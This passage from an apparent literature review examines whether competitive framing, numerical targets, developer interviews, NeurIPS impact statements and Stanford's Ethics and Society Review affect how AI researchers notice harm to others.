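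### Market wording without a market

Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us?*, changed only the wording of the decisions participants faced. They had 453 people in Toulouse choose repeatedly between taking money at an anonymous partner's expense and leaving things as they were. In one decision, for example, taking €1.25 cost the partner €3.50. Half the decisions described the options only as X and Y. The other half called them "Sell" and "Not Sell" and asked participants to imagine selling a defective product. In both versions, the partner had no say and nobody competed.

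Participants who knew only that the decision was theirs chose the selfish option 44.3% of the time with neutral wording and 58.4% with market wording. This is stronger evidence against commercial language than the experiment by Rees and colleagues, in which people who saw a business commercial were no less honest than people who saw no commercial.

The market wording told participants outright that the buyer would be better off without the sale, but it still seems to have changed how they responded to that harm. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimate that it made people less bothered by ending up ahead of their partner. Participants may also have thought it more acceptable to profit from a buyer than from a stranger with no role, because buyers usually choose to buy.

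The researchers also offset the effect by telling participants, before some decisions, that they were equally likely to end up as the person deciding or as the partner. This had been true all along, but the reminder cut selfish choices under market wording by about 19 percentage points, to roughly 40%, below the level under neutral wording without the reminder. An engineer could likewise imagine being the person in the crowd whom the software misidentifies. This might have less effect, though, because most engineers will never be mistaken for a wanted man, whereas the participants could actually have ended up as the partner.

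### Targets, records and near misses

Much AI research tries to beat a number, such as the record on a benchmark, and a team can do this without thinking about any particular rival. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) tested how numerical targets affect honesty.

Experimenters gave 154 students seven one-minute rounds in which to make as many words as possible from seven letters. They told one group to do its best and gave another a deliberately hard target of nine words a round, which only about a tenth of performances in a pilot study had reached. A third group had the same target and earned $2 for each round in which they met it. The students then checked their own work and reported whether they had made nine words. The experimenters left the room to make cheating feel safe, but they could later match each student's words to the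 report because the last set of letters was different for everyone.

On average, students with a target falsely claimed success in 11% of the rounds in which they had missed it, compared with 3% for students told to do their best. The figure was 13% for those who earned money and 8% for those who didn't, so some students lied even when they had no money to gain. They were particularly likely to lie when they had only just missed the target.

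The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of targets on lying. Nobody had told the do-your-best group that nine words was a good result, so those students had little reason to lie about it. Even students with a target reported most missed rounds honestly. But the finding about near misses is relevant to AI labs. A team whose model falls half a point short of the record can test it again with different settings and publish the best result without inventing a number.

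*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) argues more generally that management researchers have overstated the benefits of goals. It also cites research in which goals failed to serve their purpose because they were too narrow. A team told to halve the error rate of its face-recognition software could succeed without asking who suffers from the remaining errors. The word game doesn't test whether that happens, because it had no victims for the students to overlook.

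### What scientists say about competing

Scientists also compete for jobs, grants and prestige. For *The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists' Work and Relationships* (2007), Anderson, Ronning and colleagues held focus groups with 51 early- and mid-career scientists. The scientists blamed competition for strategic game-playing and less open sharing of information and methods. They also described careless and questionable research, and colleagues who interfered with peer review or deliberately made their own work hard for others to use.

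These accounts come from real careers, so they usefully supplement contests for a few pence. But focus groups can't show how common such behaviour is, and people who share grievances in a group tend to remind one another of more. The research also had no group of scientists working without competition for comparison, so some of the behaviour may have had other causes.

Most of the people hurt in these accounts were other scientists, and the participants readily noticed this. Anyone who loses a grant to a dishonest reviewer will hear about it from colleagues. People on whom research is later used usually have no way to reach the researchers, so scientists could be well aware of how competition affects their profession and still miss how it affects the public.

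### Famous problems as benchmarks

AI companies have increasingly used famous unsolved problems in mathematics to show what their models can do. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to this in a joint declaration. Tao (2026), a signatory, posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Earlier that week, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

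The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems. They argue that solutions used to be valuable mainly as a sign of new ideas. Until recently, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found such ideas along the way, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying them until students could learn them. An AI company that uses the problem as a benchmark can stop once it has the answer. The medallists call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and fear that producing answers faster and faster could work against that understanding. They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions without explaining the new methods or crediting the earlier work they build on. The mathematician Michael Harris had raised a related concern in June, writing in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that industry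 publicity misrepresents what mathematics is for.

The declaration shows how a benchmark can leave out the people involved, in this case students who learn by working on problems and mathematicians whose ideas a model has absorbed. It doesn't show that AI researchers failed to think of them. The signatories also have a personal stake, because AI threatens the prestige of the skill that won them their medals. That stake doesn't make them wrong, and it may have helped them notice the problem early.

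Some AI researchers know about these harms and disagree about how much they matter. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, and that AI is disrupting a system that gives prestige to the first person to solve a hard problem. But Nguyen also argues that technology has often made valuable skills obsolete, and that nobody mourns the old methods of finding longitude now that satellites do it. Nguyen recognizes the harm and is judging how much it matters, but the reply answers a declaration that had already named the harm, so it isn't evidence of what AI researchers notice without prompting.

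Mathematicians also compete among themselves. In the second response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, points out that universities have long judged people by their lists of publications, and finds it strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing what universities reward. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, objects to the idea that all mathematicians should put understanding first. He says that some, himself included, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that.

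Jacob Tsimerman, who won the medal in 2026 and didn't sign either, is an even clearer example. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that he most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so. He still worries that AI has put the field in jeopardy. Wanting to be first evidently hasn't stopped him from noticing this danger, though the danger is to his own profession.

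### If labs stopped saying "race"

The declaration mentions benchmarks and rushed announcements but never uses the word "race". Howlett uses it for the contest between the companies, as Tao did in a blog comment a few days earlier. The medallists didn't need the word to make their case because they were objecting to what the companies do, which wouldn't change if everyone described it differently.

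A simple model separates the effect of the word from the effect of the rivalry. Suppose a lab is deciding whether to test a face-recognition system for another week before launch. Let h be the harm to other people that the extra week would prevent, k the amount by which it would reduce the lab's chance of launching first, and V the value of launching first. Let w be the weight the lab gives to harm to others. It is 0 if the lab ignores the harm or hasn't noticed it, and 1 if the lab treats the harm as its own loss. Leaving other costs aside, the lab will run the test if

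w × h > k × V

Suppose launching first is worth $100 million to a lab, and a test that would prevent $8 million of harm delays the launch by a week, lowering the lab's chance of being first by 5 percentage points. The delay then costs the lab an expected $5 million. If w is the weight a lab gives to preventing harm relative to its own gains, a lab with a w of 0.8 values the test at $6.4 million and runs it, while a lab with a w of 0.5 values it at $4 million and doesn't. If talk of a race reduces w from 0.8 to 0.5, a lab that dropped the word would run the test.

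Suppose the rival is so close that a week's delay loses the lab 10 percentage points, or $10 million. Even a lab that counts every dollar of harm as its own will skip the test, whatever it calls the situation. Only something that reduces k or V would help, such as an agreement between the labs to test for equally long. But if the engineers have never thought of the people in the crowd, w is 0 and they won't run the test even if the rival disappears.

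Calling AI development a race could also affect the rivalry itself. Players in the Wall Street Game seem to have cooperated less partly because the name changed what they expected of each other. Similarly, a lab that hears a competitor talk about a race may conclude that the competitor won't stop to test, and then skip its own tests for fear of losing.

None of the experiments above used the phrase "AI race". To test its effect, researchers would need to vary the wording and the rivalry separately, as Bartling and colleagues did with bargaining and repetition. Engineers could plan a product release after reading instructions that describe it as either a race or a project. Half of each group would earn a bonus for finishing before another team. The researchers would count how many engineers thought, unprompted, of someone the product could hurt.

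Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the average that Huber and colleagues found, researchers need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.086² ≈ 2,100

people in each of the two groups they compare. With 100 engineers in each group, they could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.4 or more. If a small study in one lab found no effect, the word "race" could still be doing some harm.

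### Competing on safety

Rivalry doesn't have to work against safety, because labs can also compete to be the safest. Suppose that testing for another week would win the lab customers worth s. The lab will then run the test if

w × h + s > k × V

If the delay from a safety test costs $5 million and the new customers it attracts are worth $6 million, even a lab that cares nothing about strangers will run the test. Competition could also make engineers more attentive to harm, because a team trying to beat a rival's safety record has to look for dangers the rival missed.

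Competition for customers rewards safety only if customers can tell which system is safer and care about the people it might hurt. A police force that buys face-recognition software has good reason to avoid mistaken matches, which waste officers' time. It has less reason to pay extra for restrictions that would keep officers from identifying peaceful protesters. The protesters are not the lab's customers, so competition won't protect them unless a law or the threat of a scandal gives the police or the lab a reason to do so.

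A safety record is also a numerical target. A lab that just misses the top score may be tempted to overstate its result, like the students who fell just short of the nine-word target, so someone outside the lab should do the measuring.

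## What do AI developers say about harm when interviewed?

In most experiments on markets, researchers told participants what harm they could do. AI developers usually have to work that out for themselves, and researchers have interviewed a few hundred of them about it. Interviews are a weak test of attention to harm, because asking about harm draws attention to it. Interviews are more useful for learning who developers think should prevent harm, what they say gets in the way, and what first made them think about harm.

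### Forty health-care developers

*Not in my AI* (2022), by Nichol, Halley and colleagues, reports interviews with 40 people in the United States who develop tools that make predictions in health care, such as which patients may have a disease. The interviewers asked about the benefits and harms of these tools, and the developers brought up who was responsible for preventing the harms without being asked.

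Many developers recognised that machine learning could be biased, make mistakes or expose private information. In a later analysis of the same interviews, the team found that 70% of the developers made a statement showing moral engagement. One said that if the software wrongly flagged somebody for a gruelling treatment, part of the blame would lie "on our shoulders". Another wanted to know how to keep genetic data away from insurance underwriters. Several worried about money. One of them had steered colleagues away from models that predicted costs, because such models could be irrelevant to patients or even harm them.

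In the later analysis, most of the engaged statements behind the 70% figure showed only that a developer was aware of a moral issue. Fewer accepted responsibility, dealt with a conflict of interest or described an opportunity to act. The 2022 paper had reported that almost all statements of awareness also acknowledged some responsibility, or at least the developer's part in causing harm. The two analyses probably defined responsibility differently, so the reported share of developers who accept it depends partly on the definition used.

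One developer saw a moral choice in a technical setting that controls how strictly software checks insurance claims. Developers describe the difference between strict and lenient settings using precision, the share of approved claims that are valid, and recall, the share of valid claims that the software approves. If 80 of 100 claims are valid, a strict setting might approve 60 valid claims and 2 invalid ones, while a lenient setting might approve 76 valid claims and 10 invalid ones.

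Strict: precision = 60/62 ≈ 97%, recall = 60/80 = 75%

Lenient: precision = 76/86 ≈ 88%, recall = 76/80 = 95%

The strict setting wrongly refuses 20 people and the lenient one 4. The developer preferred to have claims paid, and said data scientists have "tremendous powers" here because the people they work for don't understand these measures. In this case the abstract description helped the developer see who would get hurt.

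Other statements played down the harm or the developer's responsibility for it. Nichol and colleagues sorted them into eight types. Their names for the types differ from Bandura's, so the matches with his mechanisms in the last column are approximate.

| Type of statement | What one developer said | Closest mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| No different from other fields | Identity theft can ruin a life far more than leaked health information | Advantageous comparison |
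| The status quo is worse | A person deciding on gut feeling is scarier than a computer | Advantageous comparison |
| The benefits justify the risks | Machine learning has hurt minorities, but has so much to offer medicine | Moral justification |
| Not in my AI | Bias is more of a problem for other technologies | Disregarding or distorting consequences |
| The software doesn't decide | The clinician chooses whether to treat the patient | Displacement of responsibility |
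| Off-label use | It depends on the users' intentions | Displacement of responsibility |
| Not my job | "I'm not like a health economist" | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Regulation prevents harm | Federal law already rules it out | Displacement of responsibility |

None of the types matches euphemistic labelling, dehumanisation or blaming the victim. Developers may still use euphemistic labelling, which is the mechanism most like framing. This way of analysing interviews is likely to miss it, because a harmless-sounding name can recur throughout an interview without standing out in any one statement.

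Nichol and colleagues don't claim that Bandura's mechanisms were at work in these developers' minds, and some of the statements may be true. Saying that clinicians make the decision is reasonable if they check each prediction, but it is an excuse if they are too busy to check. A developer could find out by asking how often clinicians overrule the software.

The researchers report almost no overlap between the developers who made engaged statements and those who made disengaged ones, but two of the people they quote made both kinds. One raised a possible misuse with the company, then felt "sort of okay" about going ahead because federal law prohibited that misuse. The same person said they probably wouldn't work there if they didn't think patients would benefit. Sorting people into the engaged and the disengaged may be too simple, since this developer raised a concern about harm and then stopped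 worrying.

### Important, but not part of the work

University researchers are further from the people their work affects. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at 10 North American universities. Nine of the scientists worked mainly on AI or related subjects. All 20 said it was important to consider the unintended consequences of research, but none did so proactively. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

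It costs nothing to tell an interviewer that consequences matter, so the unanimous agreement is weak evidence. The admission that they rarely think about them is more believable because it makes the researchers look worse. If 14% of all such researchers considered consequences proactively, a random sample of 20 would include none of them only about 5% of the time, since

(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

The sample wasn't random, but people who agree to discuss this subject probably think about it more than their colleagues do, not less.

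The researchers said it was hard to consider the consequences of their work because they had no established method for doing so, little experience of it, and few collaborators from different backgrounds, and because they felt pressure to publish quickly. One said that projects had technical and theoretical hurdles, and that unintended consequences were "never one of those hurdles". A full professor thought that junior colleagues lacked "enough oxygen to think about these issues".

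Card decks for brainstorming about a technology's effects already existed, but none of the interviewees reported using them. Time pressure can't fully explain why they didn't consider consequences proactively, because the two full professors in the sample didn't either, though they no longer needed publications to win promotion.

Participants also gave reasons why concerns about harm didn't apply to their own work. Some thought that good intentions made harm unlikely, and others that their work was too obscure or too early-stage to matter. Some left the question to ethics boards. Many expected scrutiny to become necessary at a later stage, but none could say when. One participant had worked on a computer-vision project that made it "easier for the NSA to spy on people". The participant hadn't anticipated this, but came to terms with it because "that is kind of why they were funding us".

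Experience changed researchers' behaviour more than believing the subject was important did. Eighteen of the 20 researchers interviewed had seen their own work have unintended consequences, and 13 described how this affected later decisions. Some adjusted a project or consulted an expert, and others abandoned an idea. One changed research topics partly because strangers on Reddit had pointed out something the researcher hadn't thought of.

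### What surprises people into thinking about harm

For *Bright and Dark Imagining*, Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 64 people who create AI systems and five executives in 2018 and 2019, when none of the organisations involved had established practices for handling the consequences of AI. From the interviews, they developed a theory that surprises during a project lead people to imagine its future, and that what people imagine depends on where the surprise comes from.

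Developers tended to form hopeful visions of AI when the technology surprised them. One had built a neural network to predict whether drugs would bind to a target, and found that it also grouped the drugs into classes nobody had asked for. Developers with experiences like this often described AI as a kind of magic. They saw harm as distant, left it to policymakers or ethicists, and relied on general safeguards such as refusing military work or adding an off switch. Meanwhile they developed their ideas with few constraints.

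Developers tended to form darker visions of AI when users or other outsiders surprised them. A developer of a healthcare robot saw that users looked frightened during the first test, and began to put ease of use ahead of accuracy and performance. An intern whose software counted pedestrians and cyclists realised that it could miss a child on a scooter or someone in a wheelchair. These developers more often felt personally responsible and built limits into the system. They also tried to understand how it worked, and came to see it as a machine they could control.

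About half of the developers mainly imagined good outcomes and about 30% mainly imagined bad ones, though many imagined both. Technical surprises happened constantly, while surprises from outside were rarer. A developer who works with the model nearly every day will therefore have many more reasons for hope than for worry, even without trying to avoid bad news.

These accounts fit the experience of the drug researchers who first thought of misuse when conference organizers asked them about it. But the evidence that surprise causes the change is limited. Developers described events from memory, and those who already worried about harm may be more likely to remember a frightened user, or to have arranged a test with users at all. Hagtvedt and colleagues first noticed that developers imagined the future differently and then searched the interviews for an explanation, so the theory needs a test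 on new people. A company could randomly assign some engineers to watch users try a product and others to run more technical tests, and later ask both groups what they would want to settle before release.

Developers may be able to consider harm before a surprise prompts them to. *Machine learning for precision medicine* reports on design exercises that encouraged developers to think about consequences for others by having them imagine themselves as people affected by a health-care system. But the developers were told whose point of view to take, so the exercises provide little evidence of what they would notice on an ordinary working day.

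### Whose job is it?

Developers who notice a harm may not act if they think someone else should deal with it. In 2022, 40 AI developers from several countries told an interviewer how much power they had to intervene, and most reported some influence. Seventeen said they could pause a project or withdraw part of a system to investigate a possible harm, 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said they had no authority to intervene.

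When choosing data or balancing one measure of performance against another, the developers interviewed often saw only a technical decision, although it could determine who benefited from the system. Of the 40 developers, 32 could describe at least one specific ethical issue, most often biased data. But a developer can know that AI can be biased without noticing that their own choice of data will bias the system they are building.

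Twenty-seven of the 40 interviewees had been unsure what the ethical thing to do was at some point in the previous five years. Asked where they had gone for help, or would go, 15 of the 40 mentioned colleagues, nine said there was nowhere, and only one mentioned the people the system affected. *Excuses, Excuses* (2025) similarly concludes that AI developers feel responsible for more than their formal role but lack a community that could examine their choices.

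In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) found the same uncertainty among a broader group. The study draws on 30 interviews from 2021 and 27 from 2023, with 44 participants in total because 13 took part both times. The researchers found participants through the attendance lists of LinkedIn events about AI. The group included data scientists, software engineers and researchers, but also managers, consultants, a lawyer and a salesperson, so the results describe people who work with AI in many roles, not specifically those who build it.

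Most of the developers interviewed agreed that AI was already having large effects on society. They found it harder to say who was responsible for the bad ones, and most often blamed the data. One participant said there was "no such thing as bias in an AI". Another said that developers "just can't blindly close our eyes" and blame what goes into the system. A third thought that no group was wholly responsible, but that only people who understood how the data reached the model could remove its bias.

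Participants also disagreed about whether acting ethically conflicted with their own interests. One expected ethics and profit to go together because customers would reject an untrustworthy system. Another, whose company was offered a government project to automate a university's scholarship decisions, blocked it and tried to convince the government that it was a bad idea, even though this apparently went against the participant's own interests. When participants accepted that goals conflicted, they consistently left the choice to other people or institutions.

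Some of this uncertainty may be justified. Vaast (2025), in *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, draws on interviews with AI developers (55 in 2020 and 43 in 2023) to argue that there are often reasonable cases for opposite courses of action. The 23 practitioners Bennett (2025) interviewed for *Artificial Intelligence and the ethics of navigating ambiguity* described relying on rules of thumb and intuition when their work was ambiguous. A developer who hesitates may have noticed the harm but be unable to decide what to do about it, which would be at most a failure of judgment rather than attention.

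### Do they blame the framing?

Developers blame time and incentives much more openly than they blame the way they describe their work. The university researchers talked about publications, and the health-care developers talked about costs and their employers' interests. None of these studies was designed to examine whether treating work as a game or a race made people less likely to notice harm.

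A few interview remarks support the idea that abstraction affects attention to harm. One developer told Hagtvedt and colleagues that computer scientists often turn problems into "weird, alternate universes of strange mathematics". Another, who was developing AI for medical systems, was busy with urgent current questions and didn't care much where they would lead. One of the developers interviewed in 2022 recalled that before the early papers on bias, people in the field had thought they were just running experiments on data. A professor told Do and colleagues that some machine-learning researchers focus on algorithms and don't worry about social issues, though the professor was describing other people.

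Developers' silence about framing in interviews is only weak evidence that it doesn't affect them. In the Wall Street Game experiment, people greatly underestimated how much the game's name would change other players' choices, and developers may be no better at judging how words affect them. Lack of time is easier to notice, and easier to admit to an interviewer than lack of interest. Interviews will therefore tend to make time and incentives look more important than framing, even if framing has the larger effect.

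The two explanations can also combine. A researcher who must publish three papers a year has a reason to describe each project by its results, and after a while may not think to describe it any other way. Extra time alone might not change that habit, as the two professors suggest.

### Who agreed to talk

People who volunteer for an interview about ethics probably differ from those who ignore the invitation. Nichol and colleagues interviewed 40 of the 76 developers they contacted. Do and colleagues told the researchers they invited that the study aimed to help people anticipate unintended consequences. Volunteers may also give answers they think an ethics researcher will approve of, although promises of anonymity reduce this problem.

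Few of the people in these studies worked at the leading AI labs. The main exception is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), in which Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Many leading companies were working towards it at the time.

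That is a striking figure, but Field and colleagues had invited 182 people. If none of the 157 who didn't take part shared this view, the true share among those invited would be

20 / 182 ≈ 11%

If all of them did, it would be

(20 + 157) / 182 ≈ 97%

Neither extreme is likely, but the interviews alone can't narrow the range. Participants were already interested in AI that improves itself, because the researchers had looked for people who had published on it, and the researchers also asked everyone about its risks.

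Interviewees readily described how competition could affect safety. In 12 interviews, participants suggested that labs might keep their most capable models to themselves to stay ahead of rivals. One participant from outside the labs worried that the public would then know less about what the models could do. Others expected the need for money to push labs towards releasing these models. A startup founder said that labs "need to and want to win against each other", and that holding a model back was expensive.

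At least some researchers at the leading labs are therefore well aware of a danger in their field and of the commercial pressures around it. But writers have discussed self-improving AI since the 1960s, and anybody who works on it has likely heard the warnings. Recognising a well-known danger is much easier than noticing one that nobody may have mentioned before, such as the possibility that a new dataset could expose somebody's address.

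## Do impact statements and ethics reviews make researchers consider harm?

Interviewers who ask researchers about harm prompt them to think about it. Until recently, nobody asked researchers to discuss harm in machine-learning papers, so older papers show what they chose to mention on their own. Since 2020, conferences and funders have increasingly required researchers to discuss harm, which gives a rough test of whether a prompt changes what they write, plan or do.

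### What papers mention unprompted

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) studied 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The papers were published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, before NeurIPS required any discussion of harm. The researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and classified how well its authors connected their project to a need in society.

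Of the 100 papers, 68 mentioned no societal need for the work. Another 17 named one without explaining how the work related to it, 11 explained the connection to some extent, and four explained it rigorously. Two papers mentioned that the work might have bad effects, and only one of them discussed those effects. In comparison, 96 papers cited performance as a merit of the work, 84 cited efficiency, and 77 cited novelty. None mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons.

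Pairs of researchers independently classified 40% of the papers and largely agreed. But a paper is an imperfect record of its authors' thoughts. Conferences limit its length, and authors write to win over reviewers, so someone who worried about surveillance may have cut a paragraph about it to make room for another experiment. Some papers may also have described methods so general that discussing harm would have been guesswork. Still, students who learned the field from its most influential papers would almost never have seen an author discuss harm, and would have had little reason to think good researchers do so.

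Nobody seems to have repeated this close reading on papers from 2024 to 2026. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) comes closest, but it covers only abstracts, which have little room for anything except the main result. Birhane and colleagues also tried automatic methods and found that these methods missed subtly expressed values. A repeat would now measure something different, because the major conferences have started asking about harm.

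### Good purposes and unmentioned harms

A paper can describe a social need at length and still leave out the harm. *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts* (Jackson and Scott, 2026) calls this "sidepromising", which it defines as developing harmful technology while using hypothetical future benefits to present it favorably and ignoring or playing down the harms.

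Jackson and Scott's main example is rescue robots. Over 20 years, the phrase "search and rescue" appeared in 155 papers at ICRA, a large robotics conference, and in about 192 at HRI, a conference on how people and robots interact. Jackson and Scott accept that some of this research is about rescue, such as work on robots that carry injured people on a stretcher or in their arms. But they argue that many other projects cover only the search, which is equally useful for surveillance or killing, and that some could hardly help in a rescue. One collection of images for training drones to find people includes pictures of people running, or apparently hiding under cars, though a person who hides from a drone is more likely to be afraid of it than to need its help.

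These counts can't show why authors mentioned rescue, and Jackson and Scott say it would be impossible to settle what each author intended. Some authors mentioned it only in passing. The counts also don't show what share of all papers mentioned rescue, or how many of the papers that did left out harmful uses. The creators of one robot, which soldiers would fire from a grenade launcher, listed surveillance and military reconnaissance alongside rescue.

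Jackson and Scott openly oppose what they call the military-industrial complex, for-profit healthcare and the "carceral state", and this affects which technologies they consider harmful. An engineer who thinks Ukraine needs better drones would classify some of the same papers differently, but could still check whether authors who promise an unlikely benefit also mention a more likely harm.

Sidepromising resembles what Bandura called moral justification. A roboticist who pictures a robot finding earthquake victims may never think of the police using it to chase people. If so, asking researchers to explain how their work helps society could make them less attentive to harm, unless they also have to explain whom it could hurt.

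### The NeurIPS statement of 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to add an impact statement on their work's possible effects on society, good and bad. It didn't count towards the page limit, and authors who saw no foreseeable consequences could say so. The organisers told authors that they wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement, but that they might reject papers on ethical grounds, so it was unclear how much the statement mattered.

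For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, and the median was 138. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, some with just "Not applicable". The rate was 25% for theoretical papers and 2% for applied ones. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. It raised the average for the 35 papers on language from about 223 words to 340. The average in computer vision, which includes face recognition, was 166.

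Ashurst and colleagues also counted words to compare how much authors wrote about benefits and harms. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. The measure is crude, as they acknowledge, because an author can describe a benefit to hospitals without using a synonym of "positive".

Even so, 80% of the statements contained at least one synonym of "negative", whereas only 2% of the papers that Birhane and colleagues read mentioned possible bad effects. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first comes from counting words in all accepted papers and the second from reading a few famous ones. But the gap is so large that the requirement almost certainly changed what authors wrote.

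Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 randomly chosen statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. The table shows how many mentioned some of the main topics, whether as a benefit or a harm.

| Topic | Share of statements | How authors mostly discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% | As a technical matter |
| Bias and fairness | 24% | Both as a technical matter and as discrimination |
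| Robustness and reliability | 21% | As a technical matter |
| Privacy | 19% | As an effect on society |
| Environment | 10% | As an effect on society |
| Jobs and work | 6% | As an effect on society |
| Misinformation and other effects on media | 6% | As an effect on society |

Efficiency, the most common of these topics, is also one of the merits that Birhane and colleagues found in most papers from before the requirement. Some authors evidently answered a question about society by repeating their method's technical strengths. Others specified who could lose out. One team warned that genetic risk scores could widen health gaps because they are more accurate for people of European ancestry.

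Nanayakkara and colleagues also found statements that named a field of application without explaining how the work would affect it, and statements that covered only benefits. Some authors described benefits at length and added a short caveat at the end. One team wrote that any method of its kind could have military uses, and that its own was "no exception". Nanayakkara and colleagues didn't count how many statements were vague or one-sided, so these examples don't show how common either problem was.

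In a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Authors who have thought about harm all along can write a good statement quickly, but most probably hadn't. An hour is long enough to notice an obvious danger, but the research was already finished by then. Neither analysis of the statements looked for projects that had changed as a result.

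### From a statement to a checklist

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist on responsible research, which included a question about negative effects on society. Its organisers said that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Authors could now discuss these effects anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page to compensate, though Ashurst and colleagues point out that authors could use it for something else.

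The checklist is still in use, and under the NeurIPS (2025) guidance, authors don't need to write a separate section on broader impacts. The preprint *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026) reproduces the checklist's instructions. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" to each question and justify the answer in a sentence or two. The organisers reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but generally not because of a "No" or "N/A" answer. Reviewers see the answers, and the conference publishes them with the paper.

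*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), a preprint on how neural networks learn, includes the answer "N/A" to a question about whether it discusses both positive and negative effects on society. The authors explained that it covers benefits but not harms or misuse because their method is itself a tool for understanding neural networks. A good purpose doesn't rule out harm, though they may well be right that such a tool is harmless. Several of the computer scientists interviewed by Do and colleagues had also inferred from their own good intentions that their work was harmless.

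Without the checklist, the authors could have left out harm without explaining why. The checklist improves openness by letting reviewers read and challenge their reason, but like the statement, it comes when the paper is nearly finished. Pang, Grossman and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Case for Anticipating Undesirable Consequences of Computing Innovations* that this is too late, because by then researchers are attached to their idea and changes take much more work. They planned to have teams at the University of Washington start a report on possible consequences early and update it as the project developed, but they didn't yet know whether this would work.

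### Making a grant depend on a plan for harm

Researchers who apply for certain AI grants at Stanford University must complete its Ethics and Society Review before the funding programme releases the money. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who helped set up the review, describe its first year in *ESR*. Applicants must describe their project's risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and explain which design decisions will reduce those risks. At least two academics, usually from different fields, read each statement and can ask for a better plan.

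Ordinary research ethics boards protect the people who take part in a study. They don't make researchers consider wider harms, and under US rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. A team that trains face-recognition software on existing photographs may never need a board's review.

In its first year, the review covered 41 proposals. The panel asked the teams behind all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41. One of the large projects was to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, and whose data the team would use. It also worried that software rewarded for keeping students engaged would concentrate on those likely to stay anyway and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. In response, the team committed to designing for classrooms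 with a teacher present, testing the system on diverse groups and working with experts on educational equity.

Another team was developing a noninvasive way to detect stress at work. It had recognised that oppressive employers could use this to monitor staff, but had offered only to take privacy seriously. After talking to the panel, it promised to explain the system's privacy protections in every paper, hoping to influence others. The tutoring team, by contrast, had changed its research plan. Both teams had already noticed at least one danger when they wrote their statements, and the panel mainly pressed them to act on it.

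Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects responded to a survey about the review. Of the respondents, 58% said it had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Even if the review had no influence on the other 12 projects, the share would be just under 40%, which is a lot for a process that begins with a statement about a page long. But the results are self-reported, and Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure attitudes beforehand. Some respondents had applied for the grant partly because of the review. The evaluation also came too early to show whether teams kept their promises.

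By late 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, its staff and founders wrote in a letter to the US National Science Foundation (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias came up as a risk in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and loss of privacy in 45%. Only 24% of the NeurIPS statements mentioned bias, and 19% mentioned privacy. Detailed questions and outside readers probably bring up more harms than an open-ended statement does. But the Stanford figures combine risks that the researchers raised with risks that the panel added, so they don't show how much the researchers noticed themselves.

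One case suggests that a prompt can help researchers notice possible harms. A Stanford team planned software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. According to the letter, the examples in the impact statement's instructions led the team to realise that someone could use the software to find poisons. This happened before the project started, whereas the drug researchers had worked for years before they were asked about misuse at a security conference, and had never thought of it until then. When the panel asked for stronger protection, the Stanford team consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and sought more help from the ethics review.

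Reviews like this are hard to expand. David Magnus, one of the founders, called this the biggest challenge in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*. Fifteen panellists handled the first 41 proposals. At the same rate, reviewing the research behind the 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020 would have taken

15 × 1,898 / 41 ≈ 700

panellists, before counting any of the papers it turned down.

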